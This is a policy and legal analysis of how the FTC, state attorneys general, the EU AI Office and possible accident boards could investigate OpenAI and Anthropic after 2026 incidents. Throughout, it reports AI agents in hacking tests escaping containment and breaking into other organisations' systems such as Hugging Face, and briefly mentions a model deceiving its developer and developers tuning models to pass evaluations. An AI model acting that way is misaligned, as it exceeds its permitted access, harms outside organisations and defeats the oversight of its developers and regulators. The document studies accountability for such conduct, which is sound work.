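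Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has argued for a strict reading of unfairness. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the law requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general tool. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in 2025, after Ferguson became chairman (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). OpenAI and Anthropic could now quote his dissent against him. But their cases differ from Rytr's because the developers or their contractors ran the 2026 tests themselves, and the models did break into other organisations' systems.

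### The 2026 investigation

The New York Post revealed the FTC's investigation on 30 September, and the FTC confirmed it the same day. Accounts of when it began differ. A senior FTC official told the Post that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", in remarks reprinted by Townhall, a conservative news site. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites a report that it had been under way for months. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) dates its start to the summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says it began before the incident with OpenAI's unreleased model.

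If Capelouto and Gold are right, the FTC was already looking into AI developers when the July incidents became public, and the incidents gave it more to investigate. If the official's "few weeks" is accurate, the FTC opened the investigation in response to them. A summer start fits the most accounts, but the public evidence does not establish when the investigation began.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. These records suit a deception case because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff did. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively.

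Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demand. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not say whether those people included OpenAI executives. On the same day, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors in the filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

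With a civil investigative demand, the FTC can compel the two companies to testify under oath in a private session with FTC staff. CBS News incorrectly stated that the FTC could compel them to testify "before Congress". Congress can, however, ask the FTC for the transcripts and documents, and the FTC's duty of confidentiality does not prevent it from handing them over. A committee in 2027 could get evidence this way that OpenAI and Anthropic did not give to Casar.

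The investigation also covers METR, which examined incidents for both companies. METR holds evidence that the FTC would otherwise have to get from the developers, including transcripts and its own analysis of them. But METR is a non-profit, and Section 5 generally does not apply to genuine non-profits, so the FTC can demand information from METR more easily than it can bring a case against it. Officials have not said publicly whether they regard METR as a witness or a possible wrongdoer.

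By 4 November the FTC had not announced legal action against anyone or given a date for the testimony.

### What the FTC can obtain

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, though the FTC usually can't obtain them for a first violation of Section 5. Its options depend on how it proceeds and on whether the company has broken a more specific rule or an earlier order.

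| Legal route | What the FTC can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative or consent order | An end to the practice, and often duties such as regular outside assessments | The FTC proves a violation, or the company settles |
| Injunction from a federal court | An order to stop the practice, but no refunds | The company is breaking the law or is about to |
| Suit for redress | Refunds or damages for consumers | For a Section 5 violation, a final administrative order and conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent |
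| Civil penalty | More than $50,000 for each violation | Usually, a breach of an earlier order or of a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy |

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not allow it to recover money, such as refunds for consumers. A company can still agree to pay as part of a settlement.

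A company's first FTC consent order matters mostly because violating it can lead to a large penalty. Facebook paid no penalty when it settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. A consent order with OpenAI or Anthropic could require live monitoring of hacking tests and regular assessments by an outside evaluator, which could make later violations very costly.

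An FTC order against a developer would have to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, ruling that a judge could not tell from such wording whether the laboratory had complied. An order to test models "safely" would have the same defect, so FTC staff would need enough technical knowledge to specify exactly what the developer must do. The order would also bind only the company that received it.

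### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection law modelled to some degree on the FTC Act. An attorney general can usually issue investigative demands under it and, unlike the FTC, can often seek fines for a first violation. Iowa's law allows fines of up to $40,000 per violation.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI. They asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and to stop the kind of tests that had led to the break-in until it could show it could run them responsibly. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*.

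The letter gave OpenAI no legal duty to stop its tests. Its request to preserve records carries more weight, because a company that can foresee a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for losing any. An early preservation letter therefore makes routine deletion like that of Nvidia's Huang much harder to defend.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Five of them had signed Bird's letter. Each of the eight filed separately in a court of his or her own state (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), although some news reports describe one joint lawsuit.

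The suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. The states allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it to be agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs, and of collecting children's personal information without adequate safeguards. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups.

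Frontier safety has a small part in these cases. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states cite cybersecurity incidents as further evidence of poor risk management. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Judges normally fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. If a state proves only that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot, it will struggle to justify a remedy that covers research on self-improving models.

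The states have also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. This claim does not require anyone to have bought a product or believed an advertisement, so it could in principle cover harm to outsiders. Courts have disagreed about how broadly it applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson.

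Florida has gone further than the other states. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the summer's incidents became public. The suit followed prosecutors' review of ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

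Uthmeier then asked the state court for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. In his motion, he cites the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation and argues that OpenAI's leaders have practically asked the government to restrain them. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the other orders he wants, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models.

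No ruling on the motion appears to be public. If Uthmeier won, he would have used a consumer protection law to impose something close to a licence for frontier development. OpenAI has strong grounds to resist. To grant the motion, a Florida judge would have to connect false or harmful conduct towards Floridians with the training of models that nobody in Florida can yet use, and then justify an order that governs work in other states. The judge would also have to specify who gives the approval and by what standard, because Florida's consumer law does not.

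Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the new officeholders could drop or change their states' suits. The suits may well continue, though, since Arizona's Democratic attorney general filed one too.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ferguson believes the United States should use its existing laws before writing new ones. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he objected to descriptions of AI agents as beings that "break loose" with desires of their own. He said records of the incidents had shown the systems carrying out instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave the instructions should be liable. He also suggested that the FTC could pursue AI developers under the authority it has over companies that fail to disclose data breaches, according to The Straits Times'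 *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He would consider new powers only if consumer protection and product liability law proved inadequate.

His description of the incidents is too simple. OpenAI's staff told their models to solve a hacking test, but nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. He does not need that description to hold a company responsible under Section 5, though, because the FTC does not have to prove intent. Intent matters more in criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

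Some of Ferguson's opponents on the left agree with him that existing law applies. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, blames Coxon's warning for "mass panic" and calls that a terrible setting for making policy. Its subtitle asks why anyone should panic when they could use existing laws. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as chair of the FTC, argued in The New York Times that laws against deception, hacking and defective products all apply to AI companies.

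Khan differs from Ferguson on whether those laws are enough. In an interview in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she called for a broader set of rules and doubted that the Trump administration would enforce the law against executives who have private lunches with the president. So there is wide agreement that developers have no exemption from existing law, but this does not establish that the law covers the most serious risks.

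Existing law can give some force even to voluntary promises. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can enforce the commitments developers made at the White House in September. A company that publicly promises to use an independent auditor and then does not may have deceived its customers. The FTC has already brought dozens of similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' data.

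But this method works only when a company has made a clear promise, and Section 5 does not itself require developers to publish a safety policy, report near misses or let outsiders test a model. If a developer says little about its tests, the FTC has little to compare with its conduct. A developer that fears prosecution could make its next safety policy vaguer. Critics also argue that investigations punish companies for disclosing incidents.

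Consumer law also fits unreleased models poorly. They have no customers, and much of the danger that worries researchers such as Coxon and Hubinger comes from models that companies train and use internally. The FTC can act before harm occurs if a practice is "likely" to cause substantial injury, but it would have to persuade a judge of that likelihood. That would be hard to do for a catastrophe that experts consider possible but cannot reliably predict, and harder still under a chairman who has insisted on proof of injury.

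The FTC could try to write general rules on frontier testing, with fines for a first violation. It would have to follow the procedure Congress set for most of its consumer protection rules, which requires it to show that the unfair or deceptive practice is widespread and to offer an informal hearing. This procedure can take years. Khan would rather have Congress create new duties directly. Her examples are bank supervision, in which officials monitor a bank's risks from the inside, and the tests a drug company must complete before selling a medicine.

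## How the European Union's AI Office investigates developers

The European Union has already created direct duties of the kind Khan wants. Its AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the models' risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and examine models, and the Commission can fine developers. Unlike the FTC, the office doesn't need to show that a company misled or injured consumers. But by early December it had only asked questions, and lawyers doubted that the Act covers the tests that went wrong that summer.

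### Which developers have duties

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

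Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

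OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties, but Meta has not. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other developers to expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Requests for information

The office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't settle its concerns, the Commission can formally request, under Article 91 of the Act, the documentation the developer has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains responsible for it.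 OpenAI faced no comparable legal risk when it left several of Casar's questions unanswered.

It is less clear whether the office can question a developer's staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview them during investigations. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* ties interviews and inspections of premises to Article 75a, which covers AI systems (products such as chatbots) but not the models underneath them. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* describes a similar limit. The office would therefore probably have to rely on documents and written answers to find out which of OpenAI's leaders knew about the agents' behaviour before July, whereas the FTC can question a witness about this under oath.

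### Evaluations with access to the model

Under Article 92, the office can test a model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines that access broadly. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and to the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't see which dangers they are testing for and adjust the model to pass. These rules have applied since 10 August,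 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to an earlier draft of the rules and asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection for the models and more legal certainty. The concern about protection is reasonable, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The final rules require experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential, but each additional person with access still increases the risk of a leak.

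An evaluation would show how a model behaves now. Evaluators could, for example, put it in a sandbox and see whether it tries to get out. To find out what happened in a particular test in July, they would need the logs, which the Commission would have to request under Article 91.

### Required changes and withdrawal from the market

Article 93 lets the Commission request changes from a developer, and a developer that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

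The European Commission's *Article 93* includes a general power to make developers comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and with representatives in the EU. Oddly, this power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate a model before ordering its developer to improve containment. A developer can avoid an order by offering its own commitments on systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

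If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

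The official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets the same 3% maximum for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, denying access to a model and ignoring a required measure. Christoph, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. He may have taken this figure from Article 99, which sets a 1% maximum for companies that mislead authorities about AI systems. Under a 1% maximum, the fine for refusing in the example would be at most €100 million, so a developer with a serious breach to hide could save up to €200 million by refusing to answer.

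Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A developer would therefore find it much harder to outlast the Commission than to outlast a House subpoena.

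### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late.

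The safety inquiry was probably smaller than that number makes it sound. According to Mondaq, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data because they had not published the required summaries or joined its informal talks. It sent separate questions to some leading developers, which it did not name, about security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release.

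On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. The office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

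Virkkunen later gave a different date for the detailed questions about the break-ins. She told reporters in Lisbon that the office had sent the questions the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The October reports may therefore have been about the August requests, whose recipients had only just become known. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* also reports that each company got two requests, and that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

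In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which incidents had happened in Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. In July, officials had said that both companies briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen said that the office had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report alone cannot solve that problem, as Anthropic's overlooked January break-in shows.

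On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December. The Commission has not announced any evaluations, findings or fines under these powers.

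### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The main obstacle to a fine is the Act's exemption for research, because the summer's break-ins all happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) explains.

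In October a Commission official offered a way around the exemption, saying that the office would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official and suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act. The reading is weak because making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, and OpenAI did not supply its model to anyone when the model broke into Hugging Face's servers.

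Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the break-ins could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If a model was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, a badly contained test could be evidence that its developer neglected this duty. The argument is much weaker for the unreleased OpenAI model that, by Hawley's account, was involved in most of the attack activity.

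The Commission can probably ask a company about a test even if it cannot fine the company for it. Article 91 covers any information needed to assess compliance, and a developer's failure to contain one model is relevant to how it handles the risks of other models it sells in Europe.

The office has the least power over a model that a US company trains and uses only internally. Such a model may never come under the Act, and an order to withdraw it from the European market would have no effect. The Commission would have to rely on its power over the company's other products. OpenAI, for example, could agree to binding commitments on internal testing to settle a case about a model it sells in Europe. But the Commission would first need a plausible case about that model.

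### Staff and outside experts

On 31 July the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office. In May, Christoph had called the office significantly under-resourced and the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is a total for one part of the office's work, so it is not directly comparable with the 38 additional staff for the whole office. A recent change to the Act has given the office more work, including supervising many AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

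The shortage of qualified evaluators may be harder to fix, because few people outside the developers have tested frontier models, and many of them have worked with the developers. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreement with Anthropic would count against METR but would not automatically rule it out. Developers can also object to an expert's independence.

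The office gets help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also sought contractors to evaluate AI agents and opened a confidential channel for developers' employees to report violations. The channel could partly make up for the office's limited power to interview those employees.

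### The comparison with social media

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises large online platforms. The Act's main duties for those platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions, although none of the early cases led to a fine within a year.

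If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as quickly as it did against X. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening that case. At that pace, a decision on the summer's break-ins would come in late 2028 or early 2029.

The AI Office could be slower still. Christoph notes that the officials who enforced the Digital Services Act had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office also has to settle whether its law applies to testing at all. President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, may press the Commission to drop the cases. European civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Binding commitments could produce changes sooner than a fine,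 but only if the companies think the Commission would otherwise win.

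## What commissions, accident boards and earlier company inquiries achieved

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, called on Congress in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* to set up an AI commission that would deliver its first report within six months. Her plan assumes that a well-run inquiry can lead to legislation quickly. Critics of investigations expect them to change little. Past inquiries give some support to both views. Congress took less than two years to investigate and change the law after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2019, but it took fifteen years to do so after tobacco executives testified in 1994 that nicotine was not addictive.

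### Baird's proposed commission

The commission's members would include the leaders of the congressional committees that deal with technology, commerce and national security. Former officials, independent experts and people from public interest groups and companies, including AI developers, would join them. They would answer four questions:

- What should the federal government's role be, and which capabilities does it have or urgently need?
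- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, government agencies and US allies share information so that regulators see risks early?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

None of these questions concerns what happened in the summer's tests. Baird wants the commission to work out a policy, while Casar and Hawley want to establish what OpenAI did. Baird doesn't mention subpoenas, and she would give developers seats on the commission. Their knowledge would help it draft workable rules, but developers could not credibly judge their own conduct.

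Six months is short compared with Baird's precedents. Only a private task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then led, worked that fast. It began in April 2002 and had a plan for sharing intelligence about terrorism within six months. The official 9/11 Commission took about 20 months. An earlier commission on the future of the intelligence agencies reported in 1996, more than a year after Congress created it.

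That earlier commission also shows that good advice may have little effect. According to Baird, it urged the agencies to turn towards new threats such as international terrorism. Yet the 9/11 Commission's *Preface* records that the institutions responsible for protecting the country had not understood how grave the threat was or adjusted to it.

### How an accident board works

An accident board investigates particular events. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The U.S. Code requires it to establish the facts and the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Its investigators can subpoena evidence, but the board can't fine anyone or write safety rules.

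After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites organisations to join the investigation as "parties", usually including the airline, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation. An organisation qualifies only if its staff, activities or products were involved and it can supply qualified people, according to Kreindler's *NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. The parties help to gather and check the facts, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The NTSB's own staff then analyse the evidence, and the board members vote on the probable cause and on recommendations to prevent another accident.

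Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, objects that the parties to an NTSB investigation are often likely defendants. A manufacturer's engineers may know better than anyone why a part failed, but they have a reason to blame the pilot. The NTSB accepts this conflict of interest because it has too few staff to investigate without the parties' help. An AI board would probably depend even more on the companies it investigated, since few outsiders have worked with their test systems.

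An accident board looks for causes and leaves blame to the courts. Suppose a contractor leaves an internet connection open during a hacking test, and a model uses it to break into a company. A court would ask whether the contractor or the developer was negligent and what they owe the victim. The board would ask why nobody checked the connection, why no alarm went off and whether other developers use the same set-up. It could then recommend changes to every developer that uses it.

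To keep these tasks apart, the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages over the accident. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies this bar only to the report containing the board's conclusions, not to the investigators' factual reports. Victims can therefore use the investigators' facts but must persuade the court of the cause themselves.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, defends keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of civil lawsuits in *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, because an NTSB investigation lacks the safeguards that let every side be heard in court. The rule may also make companies more willing to help the board, since its conclusions can't be used against them in court. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI systems, fear of lawsuits already discourages companies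 from recording the harms their own systems cause.

The NTSB is also separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Britain's AISI lacked this separation in July 2026, when it had to investigate its own test.

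CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, would be the obvious place to put AI investigators in the United States. But if it had tested a model before an accident, it might have to investigate its own mistake. There are also doubts about its independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which uses a newer name for the office, reports that officials there had been asked to report informally to the White House.

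### The limits of an accident board

The NTSB depends on others to act on its advice. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than four in five of its recommendations, though some took a long time.

The NTSB has had less success with Congress recently. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the board issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations, as it told House members who were drafting a bill in response (NTSB, 2026). The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, preferred a Senate bill that had fallen one vote short in the House in February. She called the House's alternative "watered-down", according to The Independent's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths* (2026).

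House leaders then revised their bill with the board's help. But in late July, Homendy was still asking Congress to end the standoff and enact all 50 recommendations, as de Vries (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. Congress had still not agreed on a law 18 months after the accident, even though the number of deaths was undisputed and there was an expert report.

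An AI board would also have less mature methods than an aviation board. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and investigators have decades of practice in reading them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that methods for investigating AI systems after an incident remain immature relative to the stakes. It proposes an order for collecting evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. It also examines one incident from the perspectives of the model's developer, the company using the model and an outside regulator, and shows that their different access can lead them to different conclusions. A board that could see only a model's outputs might therefore get the cause wrong.

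Investigators could also ask too little about the people in charge. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an investigation focused on a model's behaviour could end up building the company's defence for it. The paper calls for investigators to examine how the company designed the test and what its managers decided. This fits the NTSB's approach, since a management decision can be a cause of an accident, but an AI board would need access to staff messages as well as model logs.

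### Proposals for an AI accident board

The idea of an AI accident board predates the summer's incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency that would find the root cause of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. According to StateScoop, Utah officials and the Aspen Institute have also drawn on aviation for a framework under which states would investigate harm from generative AI together with developers and outside experts.

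After the attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and that the only outsiders to examine it had done so with OpenAI's consent. The proposed body could compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only after a defined trigger, and would have to limit the investigation to that incident and protect some confidential information. Arnold and Llerena also suggested giving one agency priority so that a company doesn't face several investigations of the same facts.

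Any such board would first have to learn of the incident. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI safety law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, so that investigators would have a record closer to the one a flight recorder provides.

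Members of Congress introduced two bills to create a board in autumn 2026. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a five-member board with subpoena power that would publish its findings but could not regulate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a remit that covers technical and organisational causes, near misses and failures of government oversight. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the NTSB, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

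Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November. The bill would create a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The board could open a review by majority vote but could not regulate companies or assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Luttrell and Torres's bill is more likely to attract votes from both parties, but Markey's would give the board more independence.

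President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board inside the Department of Homeland Security. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it severely criticized Microsoft's security in a report on how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board with its own statute and Senate-confirmed members would be harder to dismantle.

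Both bills are mainly about cyberattacks. Markey's emphasizes federal systems and critical infrastructure, so his board might not have investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a private company. It is also unclear whether either board would cover a model that deceived its developer without breaking into anything.

### Five earlier inquiries

A board or commission for AI may never exist, and congressional committees will probably do much of the investigating in 2027. The five inquiries below are among the best-known precedents. Committees conducted four of them, and a commission conducted the other.

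| Inquiry | Powers | Duration | Evidence obtained | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Subpoenas, of which it issued three | About 20 months, 2002–2004 | More than 2.5 million pages, over 1,200 interviews and 160 public witnesses | A law of December 2004 reorganised the intelligence agencies |
| House inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX | Subpoenas available, but staff sent 12 written requests for records | 18 months, 2019–2020 | About 600,000 pages, two dozen official interviews and five hearings | A law of December 2020 tightened aircraft certification |
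| Tobacco hearing, 1994 | Testimony under oath | One day, within a longer inquiry | Seven chief executives' denials; the key documents leaked later | Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009 |
| Facebook hearings, 2018 and 2021 | Public testimony | Two days in April 2018, and several hearings in autumn 2021 | Mark Zuckerberg's testimony in 2018; a former employee's documents in 2021 | No general federal law on privacy or children's online safety by the end of 2024 |
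| House antitrust inquiry into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google | Subpoenas available, but staff mostly relied on requests | 16 months, 2019–2020 | About 1.3 million documents, seven hearings and more than 240 interviews | Modest changes to merger fees and state lawsuits in 2022; the main bills failed |

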